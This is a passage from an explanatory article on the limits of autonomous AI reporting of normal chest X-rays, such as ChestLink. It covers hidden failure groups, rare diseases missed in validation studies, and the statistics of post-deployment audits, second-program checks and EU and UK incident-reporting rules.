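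The main example is pneumothorax, which doctors treat with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air escape and is easy to see on a film. A radiologist who reviewed the errors of a network trained on a large public collection noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. In the test films, 80% of the pneumothoraces had one. The AUC was 0.94 for these and 0.77 for those without, a difference that the overall AUC of 0.87 did not show. The network had apparently learned to recognise the drain as well as the disease.

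This is a problem for autonomous reporting, which most needs to detect untreated pneumothoraces because they can be fatal. A patient with a drain is already under treatment, and nobody would report that film as normal. Suppose a test set contains 100 pneumothoraces, 80 of them with drains, and the software catches all 80 but only 15 of the other 20. Its sensitivity is 95%, but it misses a quarter of the patients without drains.

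The same paper found a milder version of the problem in hip X-rays, where a network caught 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of subtle ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute such gaps to small numbers of cases, faint features and inaccurate labels, as well as misleading clues such as drains. These factors often occur together, because dangerous diseases tend to be less common than mild ones.

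Developers can look for such groups in three ways. A radiologist can list the subtypes beforehand and label them in the test films, but this covers only subtypes that somebody thought of. A reviewer can check the software's errors and may find an unexpected pattern, as happened with the drains, but may miss one that involves only a few films. A program can also sort the films into clusters and compare their error rates. In the pneumothorax films, 17% of films in the high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method did not separate the subtypes usefully on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands.

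*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which software fails often do not match the details hospitals record, such as age or sex, and that those details may be incomplete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that clustering may also miss these groups, because training teaches a network to ignore differences that do not help it predict the label. The features available for clustering may therefore no longer contain the difference that matters.

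### Why validation studies miss rare diseases

If a disease is present in a share *p* of films, a study of *n* films will contain *np* cases on average and has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of containing none. The table shows these values for a disease present in 1 of 10,000 films.

| Study | Films | Expected cases | Chance of no case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Danish study | 1,529 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Danish threshold study | 1,961 | 0.20 | 82% |
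| Oulu | 9,579 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Storey and colleagues | 63,083 | 6.3 | 0.2% |
| Moscow programme | 575,549 | 58 | Below 0.1% |
| Emirati visa centres | 1,309,443 | 131 | Below 0.1% |

Both Danish studies would probably contain no patient with the disease, so their results would be the same however badly the software handled it. The NHS silent trial would contain about six. Even if the software caught all six, its true miss rate for that disease could be as high as 39%. The Moscow and Emirates studies have enough films, but these came from people attending check-ups or applying for visas, among whom serious rare diseases are probably less common.

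Software can have high overall sensitivity and still miss every case of a rare disease. In the Danish threshold study, 62.8% of films were abnormal, or 6,280 of every 10,000. At 99.9% sensitivity, the software would miss about six of those. It could therefore miss every case of six different diseases, each present in 1 of 10,000 films, and still reach 99.9% if it missed no other abnormal films.

If a disease has no effect on the score, the software should sign off films that show it about as often as it signs off normal ones, which is 24.5% of the time at the strictest Danish setting. It would miss every case only in the extreme. England takes about 8.0 million chest X-rays a year, and many diseases are rare enough to appear in only about one in 10,000 of them, or 800 films. For each such disease that had no effect on the score, the software would sign off about 200 of those films a year,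 assuming it could process every film.

The proportion would be higher among young patients, because red dot signed off their normal films far more often than those of older people. An older patient's film often shows something else that sends it to a radiologist, such as an enlarged heart, while a young person with an unlabelled disease may have an otherwise clean film.

### Stricter thresholds and uncertainty estimates

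Tightening the threshold works well for a faint version of a known finding, because its score is slightly raised. It works badly for a disease that leaves the score unchanged. Moving from the 99.0% to the 99.9% setting in the Danish study would reduce the share of such films that the software signs from 47% to 24.5%, but it would reduce the share of normal films by just as much. The risk attached to each signed report is

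films with the disease signed ÷ normal films signed = films with the disease ÷ normal films

If the software signs the same share of films showing the disease as of normal films, changing that share doesn't change the proportion of signed reports that miss the disease. With one such film for every 3,720 normal ones, as in the Danish example, about one signed report in 3,720 would miss the disease at either setting. The stricter setting would reduce the number of misses only because it signs fewer reports.

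The software could also estimate its own uncertainty and pass doubtful films to a radiologist. A common method is to train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. This identifies films that fall between two categories the networks were trained to recognise. But if none of the networks has learned to recognise a rib tumour, they may all correctly rule out pneumonia, fluid and nodules on a film that shows one in a rib. Because their outputs match, the software would report the film as normal and miss the tumour.

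A test of such a method therefore needs films showing diseases absent from the networks' training data. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) trains a model to distinguish pneumonia, COVID-19 and controls, then tests it on chest films with five other findings, including pneumothorax and nodules. This is much harder than the usual test, which uses everyday photographs that look nothing like an X-ray. However, the five findings are all far more common than the diseases that a validation study would miss.

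### Possible remedies

The most practical remedy is to collect films of rare diseases on purpose. Eleven films of a disease would probably expose a complete failure, because if the software signs off 24.5% of films with a disease it cannot recognise as normal, the chance that it signs off none of the 11 is less than 5%. Finding that many cases of a disease present in 1 of 10,000 films would otherwise require about 110,000 consecutive films. Showing that the software performs well takes more cases. Thirty without a miss put the true miss rate below about 10%, and 300 put it below 1%. A set with 30 cases of each of 50 diseases would contain 1,500 films, about as many as the first Danish study.

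The cases must show the rare disease alone, because *CheXseen* found that a familiar disease on the same film hides the problem. They also need careful checking. For the CXR-LT challenge, the organisers selected 159 films that might show one of the six unlabelled findings, but at least two of three radiologists confirmed the finding on only 79. Archive films may also be too easy, because a search usually finds a disease only if someone has already recognised it. A collection will also leave out any disease that its compilers did not think of.

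Such a test would be more informative if manufacturers said what their software covers. Nash and colleagues want them to disclose the criteria they used to define "normal" in development and validation. In the case of the Dutch mass, the manufacturer would have had to state that "mediastinal widening" excluded the lower mediastinum. Hospitals could then send X-rays straight to a radiologist when the suspected disease is one the software doesn't cover.

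Anomaly detectors are meant to catch findings that the software was not trained to recognise. They measure how far a film lies from the training films in the network's internal features and flag films that are too far away. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* notes that these methods detect stark outliers but have difficulty detecting subtle changes in how an image was taken. A small tumour may be equally hard to detect because it leaves most of the film unchanged.

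Shi and colleagues built a detector that did better, recognising films with withheld diseases with an AUC of about 0.87. They trained it on features from the layer just before the network's final output. Features from the final layer gave slightly worse results, probably because training discards information there that does not help identify the listed diseases. But they trained the detector on 200 examinations in which radiologists had already labelled the withheld diseases. The network's features can therefore contain traces of a disease it was not trained to name, but developers would still need examples of that disease to find them.

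Any detector would also reduce the number of films the software can sign. At the strictest Danish setting, the software signs about 92,000 of every million films, including about 25 with a disease that occurs once in 10,000. A detector that caught half of these 25 and also flagged 10% of the signed films would send about 9,200 more films to radiologists, or roughly 750 for each case found. That is a poor yield for a single disease. If the detector worked equally well for 50 such diseases, radiologists would read about 15 extra films per case found, which many hospitals would accept.

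Unlike these methods, clinical information does not depend on what the software has learned to detect. A previous cancer or a weakened immune system noted on the request form is a reason for a radiologist to read the film, whatever score the software gives it. Excluding these patients from automation would lower the share of films reported without a radiologist, but by less than the share of patients excluded, because the software reports relatively few films of people who are ill on its own. The rule fails when a rare disease begins with an ordinary cough, or when the GP writes only "cough" on the form.

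Having a radiologist read the films of high-risk patients would not fully protect them either. The radiologists in the Google study recognised half or fewer of the "other" films as abnormal, but they had no clinical information. A radiologist who has the request form and last year's film should do better. The least protected patients would be those with mild symptoms, no known risk and a disease that was not included in the training or the tests.

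## Detecting errors when no radiologist reads the normal films

In the Birmingham study that AuntMinnie previewed, ChestLink classed 426 films as normal on which clinicians had reported an abnormality. The team could find these errors only because clinicians had reported every film. If ChestLink had issued the reports on its own, the hospital would have had 9,821 normal reports and no clinicians' reports to compare them with. Hospitals usually look for reporting errors through discrepancy audits, which compare a radiologist's report with another reading or a later result. Nash and colleagues point out that these audits are no longer available once radiologists stop reporting the films.

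Radiologists still read the films that the software doesn't report as normal, so a hospital can count the software's false alarms. It can't count missed findings this way, because they are all on films the software reported as normal, which no radiologist reads. A wrong normal report may be discovered only when the patient returns ill, which can take months.

Software that performs well before it starts signing reports may not continue to do so. Nash and colleagues warn that performance can decline, or "drift", as patients, X-ray equipment, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards change. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) write in *The medical algorithmic audit* that image differences too subtle for a person to notice can make such software fail badly.

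### Reading a random sample

The simplest replacement is for radiologists to read some of the signed films, chosen at random. Suppose the software signs 10,000 reports a year and 0.25% are wrong, as in the NHS silent trial. That is 25 errors. If radiologists read 5% of the films, or 500, the expected number of errors in the sample is

500 × 0.0025 = 1.25

and the chance that it contains none is

(1 − 0.0025)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 29%

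If the error rate doubles to 0.5%, the sample will still contain no errors 8% of the time. A year with no errors in the sample is therefore only weak reassurance. By the rule of three, it is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.6%, or 60 wrong reports a year.

Finding one or two errors is also weak evidence that the error rate has risen, because the hospital would expect that many anyway. The hospital needs a trigger, a number of errors high enough to justify an investigation. If the error rate stayed at 0.25%, the triggers in the table would be reached by chance in fewer than 5% of years.

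| Films read per year | Errors expected | Trigger | Chance of reaching the trigger if the error rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.25 | 4 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 6 | 38% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10 | 54% |
| 3,600 | 9 | 15 | 79% |

With a 5% sample, the hospital would overlook a doubling of the error rate in three years out of four. To notice it about 80% of the time, radiologists would have to read about 3,600 films, more than a third of those the software signed. At a minute per film, that would take 60 of the 167 hours the software saved. At the 5% sample's rate of 500 films a year, reading 3,600 would take more than seven years.

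Hospitals could pool their samples. Eight hospitals of this size, each reading 500 films, would have 4,000 between them and would probably notice within a year if a software update had doubled the error rate everywhere. But pooling would not reveal a problem at just one hospital, such as a faulty detector. If the rate doubled at only one of the eight, the expected number of errors in the pooled sample would rise from 10 to 11.25, which is well within chance variation.

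These calculations assume that the radiologists who read the sample are always right. If they wrongly call 1% of normal films abnormal, a sample of 500 will produce about five films wrongly counted as software errors and 1.25 real errors. Someone then has to settle each case with a second opinion or a scan. A hospital can hide the software's result from the readers by putting the sampled films, unmarked, on the ordinary worklist among those the software did not sign.

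### Sampling near the threshold

A hospital can find more errors with the same effort by reviewing the films on which errors are more likely. Suppose 15 of the 25 errors are borderline misses, all among the 1,000 signed films that scored closest to the confidence threshold. The other 10 are confident misses, spread evenly over the remaining 9,000. The table shows how many of each a radiologist would expect to find in 500 films.

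| Films read | Borderline misses | Confident misses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 500 from the 1,000 nearest the threshold | 7.5 | 0 |
| 250 from the nearest 1,000 and 250 from the rest | 3.75 | 0.28 |

Reading only films near the threshold finds ten times as many borderline misses as random sampling, and the hospital can respond by tightening the threshold. But this sample cannot contain confident misses. If those rose from 10 to 20 because a new group of patients had a disease the software was never trained to recognise, the audit results would not change.

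Splitting the sample still leaves a small chance of finding confident misses. In the example, the 250 films from the larger group would contain no confident miss in about 76% of years, and in 57% even if such misses doubled. The hospital also has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Radiologists read one in four of the films near the threshold and one in 36 of the others, so each error they find counts as four in the first group and 36 in the second. Finding one more or one fewer confident miss therefore changes the estimate by 36 errors, which is more than the true total of 25.

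Any such scheme also depends on the manufacturer giving the hospital the score for each film and not just the final classification.

### Incident reports and the manufacturer's duties

Incident reporting costs the hospital almost nothing until something goes wrong, but an error is reported only if the patient has another examination and someone reopens the old film, recognises the abnormality and files a report. Suppose half of the 25 patients have another examination, someone finds the abnormality on the old film in half of those cases, and one in five of these discoveries is reported. The hospital would then receive 1.25 reports a year, which equals the number of errors in the 5% sample, but the reports would arrive months later. Nash and colleagues expect incident reporting to be insufficient because people seldom report problems with medical devices. They still want local and national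 systems for it, since reports from many hospitals may show a pattern.

When errors come to light only by chance, most missed findings probably never lead to a correction. Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022, *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*) searched a database of 13 million radiology reports for chest X-ray reports to which a radiologist had later added a correction or other note. They found 3,469 from 1999 to 2021, but after they removed typing errors, wrong templates and similar cases, only 279 patients remained whose report had missed a finding or named the wrong side. If only a tenth of the database were chest X-rays, the 0.14% miss rate that Topff and colleagues confirmed in the Netherlands would imply about 1,800 missed findings.

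European law relies heavily on manufacturers learning about errors. Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must have a plan for collecting data on its product after sale, including clinical data. It must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if a patient has died or their health has seriously and unexpectedly deteriorated, and within two days if there is a serious threat to public health. It must also report a significant increase in less serious incidents. For a Class IIb device such as ChestLink, it must update a safety report at least once a year.

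Great Britain has had similar rules, with the same deadlines, since June 2025. Nash and colleagues note that the MHRA also plans clearer requirements for monitoring medical AI after sale.

The deadlines start only when the manufacturer knows about an incident, and a wrong normal report may go unnoticed for months. It is also debatable whether one missed nodule counts as an incident, because software with a stated sensitivity of 99% is expected to miss some abnormal films. The yearly safety report could be more informative if it included the results of random sampling, but the EU regulation does not require the manufacturer of a Class IIb device to publish the report.

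### Later scans and cancer registries

A hospital can also look for patients who received a normal report and later turned out to be ill. It could use language software to search their CT reports from the following months for mentions of a tumour, pneumonia or another relevant finding. For lung cancer, it could link its list of signed reports to a cancer registry. Radiologists would then re-read the original films to see which tumours had been visible.

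This method covers all 10,000 patients and takes little of radiologists' time. If one in 330 GP patients with a normal report has lung cancer, about 30 of the 10,000 would be diagnosed, and radiologists could re-read their films in under an hour. At the English hospital trust described earlier, reviewers found a visible abnormality on 27 of 58 such films. At that rate, about 14 of the 30 films would show a visible tumour, though probably fewer if the software had scored them all as clearly normal. A random sample of 500 films would contain, on average, fewer than one of those 14.

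The main drawback is delay. A hospital that allowed a year for diagnoses to appear would learn in late 2027 about errors from autumn 2026, and by then the software would have issued another 10,000 reports. The method also misses most diseases other than cancer, because few patients have a CT scan and a cancer registry records only cancer. Some patients have their next scan at another hospital, and a search of local records would not find those scans.

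### Using a second program

The Dutch double-reading study shows that software can find errors in finished reports. Topff and colleagues used Oxipit's ChestEye Quality, which analyses the film with one algorithm and the radiologist's report with another. It flags a case if the film seems to show a potentially important finding that the report does not mention. The main findings it looks for are nodules or masses, consolidation, rib fractures, misplaced devices, and air around the lungs, in the mediastinum or in the abdomen. It ignores other findings, such as a worn spine.

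The software flagged 5,289 of the 25,104 films, and the hospitals' radiologists confirmed a clinically relevant miss on 35 (0.1% of all films). They rejected 12 others that Oxipit's reviewer had selected, seven because the finding was not clearly present, three because it was old and unchanged, and two because it did not matter. In one confirmed miss, a radiologist had reported the X-ray of a 63-year-old with ovarian cancer as normal. ChestEye Quality marked a spot in the right upper lung, and a CT scan confirmed a metastasis. Oxipit reports a similar rate, one clinically significant error in 552 studies, from sites that use the product.

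Radiologists reviewed 5,289 flagged films to confirm 35 misses, or about 151 films per miss. In the same number of randomly chosen films, they would have expected to find about seven of those misses. The advantage over random review may be smaller than this suggests, because the study could not count misses that the software failed to flag.

Checking signed reports should produce fewer false alarms, because some of the Dutch flags arose only from vague wording in the radiologist's report. Signed normal reports all make the same claim, so the second program only has to check whether the film contradicts it.

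But ChestEye Quality would be a poor check on ChestLink because, according to Topff and colleagues, it uses the same algorithm that Plesner's group tested as ChestLink. If that algorithm gives a tumour a very low score, ChestLink signs the report and ChestEye Quality has no basis for flagging it. The two products would agree on almost every signed film, whether or not the report was right.

A program from another company is more independent, but it may still make the same mistakes. A tumour behind the heart is hard for any program to detect from the frontal view alone. Developers often train their software on labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists commonly overlook a finding, many training films that show it carry the label "normal", and different programs can learn the same error. The same diseases may also be missing from the programs' lists.

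Results from the Moscow programme suggest that different programs' errors overlap substantially. A second program re-examined the 411 known misses and caught only 130 (32%). The team had set every program to a sensitivity of 100%, so the second program should have caught nearly all of them if the programs' errors had been independent.

A second program could be useful even if it catches only some of the errors. At the Moscow rate, it would flag about 8 of the 25 errors in the example. If it flagged 500 of the 10,000 signed films, radiologists reading those 500 would find about six times as many errors as they would in a random sample of the same size. They would still miss the other 17, which both programs would have classified as normal. A hospital that uses a second program therefore still needs a random sample to estimate how many errors remain.

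### The Medical Algorithmic Audit

The methods described so far count errors. The Medical Algorithmic Audit, which Liu and colleagues adapted from a general method for auditing AI, is meant to identify the errors a system tends to make, their causes and the harm they could do. Both developers and hospitals can carry it out.

The auditors first define what the software is for and what benefit the hospital expects. They then map the path from the X-ray machine to the treatment decision and list what could go wrong at each point. Next they collect the documents and test data, including a description of the films used in training. During testing, they look for features the errors share and for surprising errors, such as an obvious abnormality that the software missed. They also compare results across groups of patients and, if possible, alter images to provoke mistakes. A hospital rarely gets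 access to the program's code, but it can do most of this by submitting films and examining the results.

The auditors decide which risks to deal with first by scoring each one for severity, frequency and how hard it would be for staff to detect the error before it caused harm. In an earlier audit of hip fracture software, they left out the detection score because most of the errors were hard for staff to detect and the scores would all have been similar. In autonomous reporting, however, the detection score changes the most. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 4 and the auditors multiply them. A missed tumour might score 4 for severity and 1 for frequency. If a radiologist also reads the film, detection might score 2, for a total of 8. Without the radiologist, it might score 4, for a total of 16. Liu and colleagues stress that such numbers only rank risks and do not measure whether a system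 is safe.

Birmingham has applied this kind of audit to ChestLink. Aditya Kale, the hospital's medical algorithmic audit lead, led the validation study published in 2025, and Liu and her co-author Alastair Denniston also worked on it. Kale told Oxipit that the team was examining the disagreements and modelling what would have happened to patients if ChestLink had missed their diagnosis. He considers the results good enough to continue, but wants to run the software in "shadow mode", effectively a silent trial, before using it fully.

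The Birmingham audit was possible because the films dated from 2018 and all had a clinician's report. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the correct answer is often unavailable once software is in routine use. They suggest using incident registers and staff comments instead, and stating the limits of these sources clearly. These sources provide especially little information about autonomous reporting, so an audit would have to use a random sample of films or later diagnoses.

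The hospital could also keep its 2018 films as a fixed test set and run every new version of ChestLink on them before using it to report on patients. This would reveal an update that had made the software worse, but not a problem with a new X-ray machine, because the 2018 films were taken on older machines.

If an audit finds a serious weakness in the software, the developer can retrain it or change the threshold. The hospital can add human checks, stop using the software for certain patients or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share responsibility for monitoring and to exchange what they find.

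### Published data on ChestLink in use

The public evidence about ChestLink's performance in live use seems to consist of statements by Oxipit, the company that makes it. The best known is still the claim that ChestLink made "zero clinically relevant errors" during the pilot phase, when staff checked its reports. Oxipit has published an error rate for radiologists at sites that use ChestEye Quality, but apparently no equivalent rate for reports that ChestLink has signed. Oxipit's website also has an account of a clinic that uses its autonomous reporting, which mentions "real-time quality assurance" as a second layer of safety. If this is ChestEye Quality, it may protect patients from radiologists' errors but would do little to protect them from errors by ChestLink.

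Besides Oxipit's dashboard and periodic audits, hospitals can use Sectra's Amplifier Observer, which tracks how their AI applications behave over time. According to Sectra (2026), it covers applications delivered through the company's own Amplifier Services.

Tools that track how many films the software signs can detect some faults quickly. Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 eligible films a year and ChestLink signs 10% of them, or about 192 a week. The weekly number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 13. If a new X-ray machine reduced the share to 8%, the number would fall to about 154, and staff could notice within a week or two without reading any films.

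The number of signed reports is almost useless for detecting missed findings, however. If errors doubled from 25 to 50 a year, the software would sign 10,025 reports instead of 10,000, but the yearly total changes by about 95 through chance alone.
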